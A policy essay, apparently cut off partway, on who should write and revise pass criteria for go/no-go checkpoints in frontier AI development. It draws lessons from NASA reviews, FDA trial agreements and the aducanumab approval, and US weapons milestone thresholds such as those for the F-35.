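# Who should set the pass criteria for go/no-go checkpoints on AI development

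## What a go/no-go checkpoint is and who can write its pass criteria

A go/no-go checkpoint is a planned decision point at which a project may continue only if it meets stated criteria. Engineers and product managers also call it a stage gate, after a method that Robert Cooper developed in the 1980s for taking new products from idea to launch. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide from a British innovation network, describes how a project team brings agreed deliverables to the gate and someone tests them against agreed criteria. The project then moves to the next stage with more money, goes back for more work, or ends.

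Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, also face go/no-go decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, include among these whether to start a large final training run and whether to release a model. More generally, *Manage*, part of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for determining whether an AI system's "development or deployment should proceed". The company that built the system, a public authority, or a body independent of both could write the criteria for these decisions.

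### The parts of a pass criterion

A pass criterion has five parts: a measure, a level, a standard of evidence, a decision rule and a consequence. One example in KTN's guide, a projected compound growth rate of 6% or better for the product's market, supplies only the measure (growth) and the level (6%). The standard of evidence specifies whose projection counts and how much data must support it. The decision rule determines whether a project fails outright if its market is projected to grow 5.9%, or whether a manager may weigh the miss against other merits. The consequence is what follows from failure, which may be rework, delay or cancellation.

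A change to any one of these five parts can weaken a criterion. In AI, the standard of evidence is a weak spot because a test shows only what the testers managed to draw out of a model, and testers who try too little will underestimate the model's abilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore asks developers to leave a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often leave none.

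A single document can also set different decision rules and consequences for different levels of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable one of its catastrophic scenarios, if the developer cannot mitigate the risk. Below that critical level, the developer keeps more discretion and will "consider both potential risks and benefits".

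### Four jobs and three kinds of criteria-setter

"Setting the criterion" can refer to four separate jobs: writing it, measuring the system against it, deciding whether the project continues, and changing the criterion later. One party can do all four jobs, or they can be divided among as many as four parties.

NASA, the US space agency, splits up the jobs of setting criteria, reviewing a space flight project and deciding whether it proceeds. Its checkpoints are called Key Decision Points. The success criteria for the reviews that lead up to them are in a separate engineering directive, so a project manager does not simply write her own. The manager conducts the major reviews together with an independent Standing Review Board, which works under conflict-of-interest rules. A Decision Authority then determines whether the project moves to its next phase. For human space flight and for projects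 above $2 billion, that is the agency's Associate Administrator or a delegate. A manager who wants to depart from a requirement has to go through a process for deviations and waivers. Because all of this happens inside one agency, the split does much less to guard against the agency's own strong desire to launch than against a manager's attachment to her project.

Making one job independent may not help much if an interested party holds another. An outside laboratory may measure honestly against a level that the developer chose because its model was sure to meet it. A regulator's strict level achieves little if the developer runs the test and shares only the result. People most easily overlook the job of changing the criterion, but whoever can rewrite it after a failure effectively controls the go/no-go decision.

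The criteria-setter is whoever writes the pass criteria. In AI this is usually the developer, and the criteria are then called self-set. Anthropic's thresholds are one example. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, which state how a company will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Criteria written by a public authority are regulator-set. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration fixes the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

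A third party, meaning a body that is neither a developer nor a regulator, can set the pass criteria. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for setting common minimum thresholds. Every company would measure them in the same way, and any company could set stricter ones. Like most outside criteria, these thresholds would be voluntary until an oversight body had the power to audit companies and enforce them.

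### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, rates a model "High" for cyber risk if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch a similar limit for AI, under which a system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

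The two can give different answers about the same model, because ability is only one ingredient of harm. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. Take some invented figures. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million. A new model lifts the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%. Expected harm is now $45 million, which is $25 million more. A risk threshold that allowed $10 million of added harm would stop this model. But suppose the developer offers it only to vetted users, and attempts and success rates hardly move. The model then passes, although its abilities have not changed at all and a capability threshold would treat it exactly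 as before.

That extra $25 million is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond a baseline. If competitors' models have already pushed yearly harm to $45 million, a developer that uses that level as its baseline can report a marginal risk of zero. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk may rise undetected when developers use shifting baselines like this one.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled type because they concern harm directly, but also the harder to apply. There have been few AI incidents to learn from, and rare, very large harms are difficult to estimate in any field. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Anterola and colleagues tried a similar approach and also struggled to estimate risk. Their cyber calculation relies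 largely on illustrative values they chose themselves, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a numerical estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry body, takes a similar view. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk and track it more closely than training compute does. They are the most common type of threshold in company frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out drawbacks that apply to any threshold. It draws a discrete line although most risks vary continuously, and people tend to base that line on what they can measure.

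The type of threshold affects who should write it. A risk threshold reflects a judgement about how much harm the public should tolerate, and a company has no special standing to make that judgement. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" for that task. A capability threshold depends much more on close knowledge of what models can do, where the developer has the advantage.

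### Where a checkpoint can sit

An AI developer can place a checkpoint before training, before internal use or before release. The timing limits what the pass criterion can measure. Before training there is no model to test, so the criterion has to be based on forecasts or planned computing power. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it is a poor proxy for risk.

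Just before release, testers can examine a finished model, and outsiders can see more than at any other stage. But a checkpoint at release comes late, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. A checkpoint at release can't prevent harm from that earlier use, or from the theft of a model that the company never meant to publish. Company frameworks partly cover the period before release. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of twelve frameworks by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

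### Why the timing of the choice matters

The people who know most about an AI system often gain most from its passing a checkpoint. Koessler and colleagues describe relevant knowledge as split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about hostile actors and society's weak points. A regulator may therefore measure the wrong thing if it writes the pass criteria without the company's help, but a company that writes them alone has a product whose release depends on the result.

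Pass criteria written early may be wrong because nobody yet knows what the system will be like, but later changes to them may be self-serving. The standard defence against self-serving changes is pre-specification, which means fixing the criterion and the method of analysis in a dated record before the results exist. Koessler and colleagues favour it because companies have "strong incentives to argue that risk estimates are acceptable in hindsight". They also concede that a company that can no longer adjust the limit has more reason to produce a low risk estimate.

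A checkpoint can go wrong in two ways. A false pass lets through a system that the checkpoint should have held back, and a false stop holds back one that should have gone through. Late choice raises the rate of false passes even when every single test is fair, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing one test. If the developer names the test beforehand, the chance of a false pass is 5%. Now let the developer run five independent tests and pick the best result afterwards. The system fails all five with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. The chance of a false pass is therefore

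1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

With ten tests to choose from, the overall chance of a false pass would be about 40%. Tests that overlap in what they measure would raise the chance less, since a system that fails one will tend to fail the others. To keep the overall chance at 5% with five independent tests, each test would need a false-pass rate of about 1%.

Nobody in this example has to fake anything. The same is true in psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that freedom in collecting, analysing and reporting data pushes the rate of false findings far above the nominal 5%. Freedom over the pass mark is worse than freedom over the test, because a developer that may set the pass mark after seeing the system's score can pass any system.

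Under the opposite rule, a system must pass all five tests, so an unsafe one will almost never get through. But a safe system that passes each test 95% of the time will fail at least one of them, and so be falsely stopped, 23% of the time. Whoever writes the decision rule is choosing between these errors. A developer bears all the losses from a false stop and perhaps only part of the harm from a false pass, so it will not weigh them as the public would.

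### Telling drift from correction

Threshold drift is a change in a criterion, or in how people read it, after someone knows or can guess the results. Many late changes are not threshold drift. Research psychologists have the most practice with this problem, because many now register their plans before collecting data and seldom follow them exactly. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) cites a check of 27 registered studies in a leading journal, which found that 93% departed from their plans at least once. It lists reasons for such departures, including typing errors, data that would not support the planned analysis, and new knowledge about which methods work. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that a departure can even make a test more severe or its conclusion more valid.

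A ban on changing the criteria would therefore lock in mistakes. It makes more sense to ask who made each change and when, whether it made the criteria stricter or looser, and what record was kept of it.

The timing of a change matters most. Suppose a company discovers that a third of the answers in its biology test are wrong. If it finds and fixes the errors before testing the new model, it is making a correction. If it looks for errors only after the model has crossed the danger threshold, the errors may be just as real, but the company would probably never have looked if the model had stayed below the threshold. Who made the change matters for the same reason, since an independent reviewer with no stake in the model has less reason to look for only one kind of error.

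Any single loosening of a pass criterion may be justified, but a series of honest corrections should not run heavily in one direction without some explanation. Zhu traced the commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks across twelve pairs of successive versions. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not simply shrink.

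Where companies published an account of the revision, it failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient reading that gives credit for naming the general class of commitment. On the strict reading, the accounts missed 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models and without a second human coder, and he draws no conclusion about motive.

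A late change to a criterion is much easier to judge if the AI developer reports the model's results under both the original and new versions. Willroth and Atherton similarly advise researchers who depart from a plan to report the results of the original analysis next to those of the new one. If the model passes under both versions, the change did not affect the decision. If it passes only under the new version, the decision depends on the reasons for the change, and someone other than the developer ought to examine them before the model goes any further.

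## Drug approval: criteria agreed before the trial, and the aducanumab exception

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company, known as the sponsor, understands the drug better than anyone at the FDA and may earn billions of dollars if the drug is approved. AI developers are in much the same position with their models. The sponsor usually drafts the pass criterion, and the FDA accepts or refuses it. Both must then keep to that dated text while the trial runs.

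### From the first human dose to an agreed plan

Sponsors generally test a drug in people in three phases, which may overlap under the federal rule (eCFR, *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*). In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses the body tolerates. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit and common side effects in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, which may enrol thousands, supply most of the evidence for approval.

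The sponsor can ask for a meeting with the FDA at the end of Phase 2, before it commits serious money to Phase 3. Under eCFR's *§ 312.47 Meetings*, it sends the agency its results so far and its protocols (detailed written plans) for the coming trials at least a month before the meeting. The two sides then try to agree on what each trial should show and how. FDA staff take minutes, which become part of the permanent record of any agreement. If the sponsor runs the trial as agreed, the FDA presumes the design is good enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise.

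Much of the negotiation concerns the primary endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds. The FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, which reflects how patients feel, function or survive. A sponsor may instead propose a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or the size of a tumour, which is often quicker to measure but only predicts a benefit. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks for scientific evidence linking any surrogate to an outcome that matters to patients.

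The sponsor also proposes an analysis plan. If it wants to count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths over three years, the plan has to specify how to treat a patient who stops taking the pills after a week, what to assume about patients the trial loses contact with, and which statistical model to use. Any of these choices could change a close result, so the FDA wants enough detail for someone else to reproduce the main analysis, plus further analyses to check whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions.

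The usual pass mark is a two-sided p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the trial if the drug did nothing. A two-sided test counts differences in both directions, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial enough to pass.

### The written agreement and the exception to it

For its most important trials, a sponsor can ask FDA for a written agreement on the design, which is firmer than meeting minutes. Under the procedure in FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the sponsor submits a complete protocol with specific questions, and the agency aims to respond within 45 days. An agreement covers the critical parts of the design, such as who may enter the trial, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. Trials that have already begun do not qualify.

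The FDA can refuse to agree, but that alone does not stop the sponsor from going ahead with the trial, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*. A sponsor that goes ahead spends its money knowing that the FDA may not accept the evidence.

Once the trial is under way, the sponsor and the FDA can change the agreement together in writing. The FDA can also change or cancel it alone, but only if the director of the reviewing division finds a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. The sponsor cannot do either alone. Companies dislike this clause, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each cancellation makes the whole scheme less valuable, especially when a study is nearly finished. Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement"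 Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) reported that the next version of the program might play down the word "agreement". However, the FDA told industry that cancellations happen less than 1% of the time, according to a later summary in Pink Sheet.

One of those rare cases involved Amarin, the maker of a purified fish-oil drug. Amarin and the FDA had agreed on a trial called ANCHOR, with a reduction in triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as the endpoint. The drug met that endpoint, but in 2013 the FDA cancelled the agreement because large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. The FDA had changed the criterion after the results were known, which pre-specification is supposed to prevent. But its reason came from outside Amarin's trial, and it had no commercial stake in the outcome. Amarin was already running a trial of more than 8,000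 patients that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events. These fell by about a quarter, and the FDA approved the drug for wider use in 2019, although some researchers suspect that the choice of placebo exaggerated the benefit. The cancellation delayed wider use of a drug that may well have worked, but it let the FDA decide on much better evidence.

An agreement does not guarantee approval, even if both sides keep it. It fixes the measure, the level and most of the standard of evidence for one trial, but the FDA still judges the application as a whole. The agency needs this freedom because a drug can meet its endpoint and also damage the liver. Its reviewers typically receive the data on individual patients, so they can rerun the sponsor's analysis rather than rely on its summary. They may also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose votes do not bind the agency.

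### Hiding the results while the trial runs

A criterion fixed in advance is easier to keep if nobody with a stake in the outcome knows how the trial is going. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. But someone has to check the results during the trial, because the drug might be killing people. In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee does this. It is a small group of doctors and statisticians who see the results by treatment group, while the sponsor does not. The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, so their independence depends on conflict-of-interest rules and on their having no stake in the drug.

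The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why such committees exist. It tested drugs that doctors were already giving to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats. In 1989 its monitoring board saw more deaths among patients on two of the drugs and recommended stopping that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, in groups of nearly equal size.

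Looking early creates a statistical problem. If a committee checks a useless drug once at the halfway point and once at the end, and would declare success at p < 0.05 either time, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 8%, counting both directions. Stopping boundaries correct for this. Under a widely used rule devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, the bar at look *k* of two equally spaced looks is

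z = 1.977 × √(2/*k*)

where z is the size of the difference relative to its statistical uncertainty. The bar is therefore about 2.80 halfway through and 1.98 at the end, which correspond to p-values of about 0.005 and 0.048. Only overwhelming early evidence stops the trial, and the final test is barely harder than it would have been without the early look.

A committee may also recommend stopping for futility, when a trial looks unlikely to succeed. Statisticians estimate the conditional power, which is the chance that the completed trial would meet its endpoint, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. The committee compares this estimate with a cut-off that the sponsor wrote into the protocol.

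AI developers have no natural equivalent of blinding in drug trials. They can run most tests on their own models before writing down any criteria, whereas a drug company cannot quickly and privately run a Phase 3 trial and then propose an endpoint it knows the drug will meet. A dated document would show when an AI developer committed to a criterion, but an outsider would need access to the developer's test logs to know whether it already had the results.

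### Does fixing the outcome early change the results?

Registration makes part of the plan public. Sponsors enter their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website that opened in 2000, and name their primary and secondary outcomes. The site keeps dated copies of later changes, so anyone can compare the published paper with what the investigators said they would measure.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined how trial results changed around the time the registry arrived. They looked at 55 large randomized trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US public funder. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did.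 All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the drug had a significant positive effect on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, almost half of these trials might have reported a success. That is close to the rate in the earlier trials, and it is what we would expect from the calculation above for picking the best of several outcomes.

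Still, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it did, and they test several other explanations. Tougher comparison treatments do not explain the drop, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the drug with a placebo. Industry involvement doesn't explain it either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which should have made results more favourable. Better routine care is harder to rule out, since it leaves less room for any new drug to help.

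According to the funding dates in the paper, 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, when there was no public registry, so their investigators must have registered them partway through. That could still have committed them to a criterion before they saw the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols. Outside investigators initiated most of the earlier trials, while NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones through cooperative agreements. Some of the drop may therefore also reflect a public body's part in writing the criterion, and not only when it was written.

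Registration also does little if nobody compares the paper with the plan. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues made that comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks starting in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed standards that require authors to report planned outcomes and declare any changes. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new.

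The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, typically after a delay of about three months. Some editors defended the papers and argued that the team had treated registry entries and protocols too mechanically. This objection has some merit, since a discrepancy can have an innocent cause, and COMPare did not set out to prove that authors had switched outcomes to get better results. But readers could not tell whether a change was innocent or self-serving when the paper didn't disclose it. The FDA is better placed than a journal editor to act on such changes, because it has the protocol and can withhold approval.

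### Aducanumab

The FDA departed from this system with aducanumab, an antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, although earlier drugs that targeted it had failed to help patients.

The American company Biogen ran two Phase 3 trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 18 months. The primary endpoint was the change on an 18-point scale of memory, judgement and everyday functioning, where a higher score means worse dementia.

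Biogen had planned a futility analysis for when about half the patients could have finished the trials. The cut-off was a 20% chance of success. The analysis pooled data from the two trials to predict how each would end, assuming the drug would work about equally well in both. The forecast fell below the cut-off, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019.

Patients had gone on visiting clinics in the meantime, and the larger dataset looked different. In October 2019 Biogen announced that EMERGE had met its primary endpoint after all and that it would apply for approval. The results, as differences from placebo, were these:

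| Trial | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 0.39 points less decline (p = 0.012) | 0.26 points less decline (p = 0.090) |
| ENGAGE | 0.03 points more decline (p = 0.833) | 0.18 points less decline (p = 0.225) |

In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo. Biogen had specified the endpoint and analysis in advance, and stopping a trial for futility does not raise the chance of a false success, so this was not an ordinary case of outcome switching. However, the interpretation of ENGAGE changed after the results. Biogen argued that ENGAGE had failed partly because fewer of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough, as a mid-trial protocol change had come too late for many of them. This may be true, but Biogen developed the explanation after seeing which trial had failed.

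The effect on the standard of evidence was large. If two trials of a useless drug both have to succeed, the chance of a false pass is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. If one success is enough and the sponsor may explain away the failure, it is

1 − 0.975² ≈ 4.9%

which is about eighty times higher. No explanation for a failed trial should count for much unless the sponsor can test it on new patients.

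Reviewers inside the FDA disagreed. The clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, while the lead statistical reviewer found the evidence unconvincing and called for another trial. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisory committee whether EMERGE on its own provided strong evidence of effectiveness. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The committee also voted on whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence in light of everything else. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain. But five members accepted that the drug affected the underlying disease process, and the other six were uncertain.

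In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, accelerated approval. This route allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided that the sponsor then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the surrogate was a reduction in amyloid plaque. FDA officials had said at the committee meeting that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the members never voted on the criterion that the drug passed. Three of them resigned in protest.

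The FDA had a serious defense. Aducanumab had cleared amyloid plaque in every trial that measured it, and cleared more at higher doses. Patients had a fatal disease and no treatment that acted on its course, and many were willing to accept uncertainty. Congress and the FDA had created accelerated approval for such situations, and advisory votes don't bind the agency. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, later slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 patients, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. That result gives some support to the agency's use of amyloid as a surrogate, but it does not show that aducanumab itself helped anyone. About a third of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had developed swelling in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

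Critics could accept all of this and still object to the order of events. Amyloid reduction was available as a surrogate before the trials began, and Biogen and the FDA could have agreed to use it then and publicly debated whether it was good enough. Instead, the FDA turned to it after its advisers had found the clinical results unconvincing. The European regulators' expert committee reviewed the same trials and recommended refusal in December 2021.

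After an 18-month investigation, two US House committees reported in December 2022 that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and that the agency had failed to document some of its contacts properly. The two sides had also worked for months on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA reviewed aducanumab under the ordinary standard for about nine months, then switched to accelerated approval within about three weeks. The FDA's internal review concluded that the contacts had been appropriate, given the complexity of the data and the need for a treatment.

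Close contact between sponsor and regulator is normal before a trial, and the end-of-Phase 2 meeting exists for that purpose. This contact is fairly safe because neither side knows yet which endpoint will favour the drug. After the results are in, the sponsor and regulator can end up searching together for a way for the drug to pass. The House investigators showed that the FDA had lost some of its distance from the applicant, a finding that did not depend on evidence of corruption.

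The approval letter gave Biogen until 2030 to report on a new trial to confirm the drug's benefit. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment for the drug to patients in clinical trials, and sales stayed very low. Biogen dropped aducanumab in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, without the promised confirmation, attributing the decision to its business priorities. By then Congress had given the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This strengthens the follow-up requirement attached to a provisional pass, but the FDA can still switch to a different approval route after seeing the results.

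### Who pays the regulator

The FDA has its own conflict of interest. Since 1992 drug companies have paid user fees to fund the review of their products, and these fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the agency's human drugs program. In fiscal year 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency doesn't lose money by refusing any one drug.

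Any influence is more likely to come through the terms of the arrangement. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with industry. According to the FDA, these goals have included the Special Protocol Assessment since 1997. Industry therefore helps decide how fast the agency must work and which services it must offer, and an agency that depends on the fees has reason to keep companies in favor of renewing them.

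It is hard to show that this has lowered standards. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline later had more safety withdrawals and new warnings than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it is evidence against the deadlines, not necessarily against industry funding. The fees have also paid for reviewers who can challenge a sponsor's analysis plan, and patients wait far less time for decisions than in the 1980s. An AI regulator would need similar expertise, and developer fees would be an obvious way to pay for it. The risk of lowering standards would be smaller if the legislature set fixed fees without first bargaining over the regulator's goals.

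### One pivotal trial by default

In 2026 the FDA changed how much evidence it normally expects from every sponsor. For decades it usually wanted two pivotal trials, which are the trials a sponsor relies on to prove effectiveness. A 1997 law let it accept one, together with confirmatory evidence such as data from a related disease or knowledge of how the drug works. The agency decided disease by disease when to do so.

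In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) made a single pivotal trial, previously the exception, the default basis for approval. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. They point out that single trials had already supported most approvals in some fields, such as cancer. They accept that a second trial cuts the chance of a false success for an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that sponsors now know much more about how a drug acts on the body before Phase 3, so sponsors seldom test inert substances. A second trial also takes years and may cost $30 million to $150 million. And two trials can both mislead if they use a poor comparison treatment or a dubious endpoint, so Prasad and Makary would rather have reviewers concentrate on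 making one trial good.

This argument is stronger when fewer of the drugs that reach Phase 3 are effective. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 drugs work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If each drug needs to pass one trial, 90 good drugs pass and so do about 22 useless ones, which make up a fifth of all approvals. If each needs to pass two, 81 good drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one useless one. The second trial prevents about 22 false passes but wrongly stops 9 more good drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones pass a single trial, so the case for a second is much weaker. Alzheimer's disease is closer to the first example because so many drugs for it have failed.

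The draft guidance of June 2026 takes account of this and is more cautious than the February announcement might suggest. When there is little reason beforehand to expect a drug to work, the FDA may require a stricter significance level than usual from a single trial. It generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Its divisions may still recommend a second trial, for instance when the first leaves out part of the population likely to use the drug.

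Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former top officials had concerns about how the FDA developed and announced the policy. Two officials presented it in an opinion article four months before the agency published a draft for comment. According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, the change had already pushed out at least one high-ranking official. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

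Both men have since left their posts, Makary on May 12, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA* (2026), but the policy remains in place. Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* reported soon afterwards that his reforms would stay. Public comments on the draft guidance closed on September 22. As of early December 2026, the FDA had changed its default practice but the law was the same, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only exceptionally compelling ones, and in September its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

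For a trial that has not started, the new default changes the criterion before any results exist. The change is more awkward when a sponsor planned two trials and already knows the result of the first, because if that trial succeeded, the sponsor can now try to skip the second and avoid the risk of a contradictory result. A sponsor that has already run both trials cannot drop the one that failed, because the draft guidance says the FDA weighs all relevant trials. A well-run trial that finds no effect, and is precise enough to rule out a meaningful one, can call a successful trial into question unless there is a "clear and compelling explanation" for the difference. In the aducanumab case, the FDA's clinical reviewers and its lead statistical reviewer disagreed about whether Biogen had such an explanation.

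## US weapons programs: separate bodies write the requirement, test it and decide

A drug company settles a trial's endpoints with a separate organization, the FDA, before the trial starts. For a new US weapon, the Defense Department sets the requirements, pays for the work, runs the tests and decides whether the result is good enough, so Congress and the Pentagon have split these jobs among different offices. A military service proposes what the weapon must do. Until 2025, a joint council had to validate most major proposals. An independent office reports on the tests to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the program continues.

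### The milestones

The largest programs pass three checkpoints. Each one lets the program spend more money on something that is harder to undo.

| Milestone | What approval releases |
|---|---|
| A | Work on prototypes and unproven technology |
| B | Full engineering development, with the first full baseline for cost, schedule and performance |
| C | Production, usually in small early batches |

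After Milestone C comes a further decision on full-rate production, which has to wait for tests under realistic conditions.

The Pentagon commits to a particular design at Milestone B. A RAND study of Air Force programs, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), found that those with extreme cost growth had typically passed Milestone B too early.

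For the costliest programs, the decision authority is typically the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment. The same official approves any change to a program's baseline, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Under Secretary can therefore also change part of the pass criterion.

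### Key performance parameters

A key performance parameter is a capability so important that a weapon without it may not be worth buying. Each has an objective, which is what the service wants, and a threshold, which is the least it will accept. For the Air Force's version of the F-35 fighter, one parameter was combat radius, the distance the aircraft can fly to a target and still return. The objective was 690 nautical miles and the threshold was 590. A program manager can trade range against cost or weight between those two values, but a design that falls below 590 can go ahead only if someone changes the requirement.

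For joint programs like the F-35, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council was responsible for the requirements. Its members were the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officers of the services. If a program could not meet a threshold, the council could lower it, temporarily accept the shortfall, or send the program back for more work.

In 2011 the F-35's managers estimated its combat radius at 584 miles, short of the required 590. Early the next year the council kept the requirement but changed the speed and altitude assumptions behind the estimate, so the aircraft met it again. The council also allowed the Marine Corps version to use 600 feet of a ship's deck for takeoff instead of 550.

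The council made both changes after learning that the aircraft would fall short, so they fit the definition of threshold drift. They may still have been sensible, since six miles of range would hardly justify redesigning a fighter, and pilots do choose efficient speeds when they can. The change to combat radius is harder for an outsider to notice, because the published level stayed the same while the method of measuring it changed.

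The council was separate from the F-35 program office, but its members came from services that badly wanted the aircraft. It was not demanding with other programs either. GAO reported in 2008 that the council had validated virtually every proposal submitted since 2003, most of them sponsored by the services.

### The independent test office

Engineers can show on a test range that a radar meets its specification. Operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can use a weapon to win a fight. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes this as whether the weapon "will actually be useful in combat".

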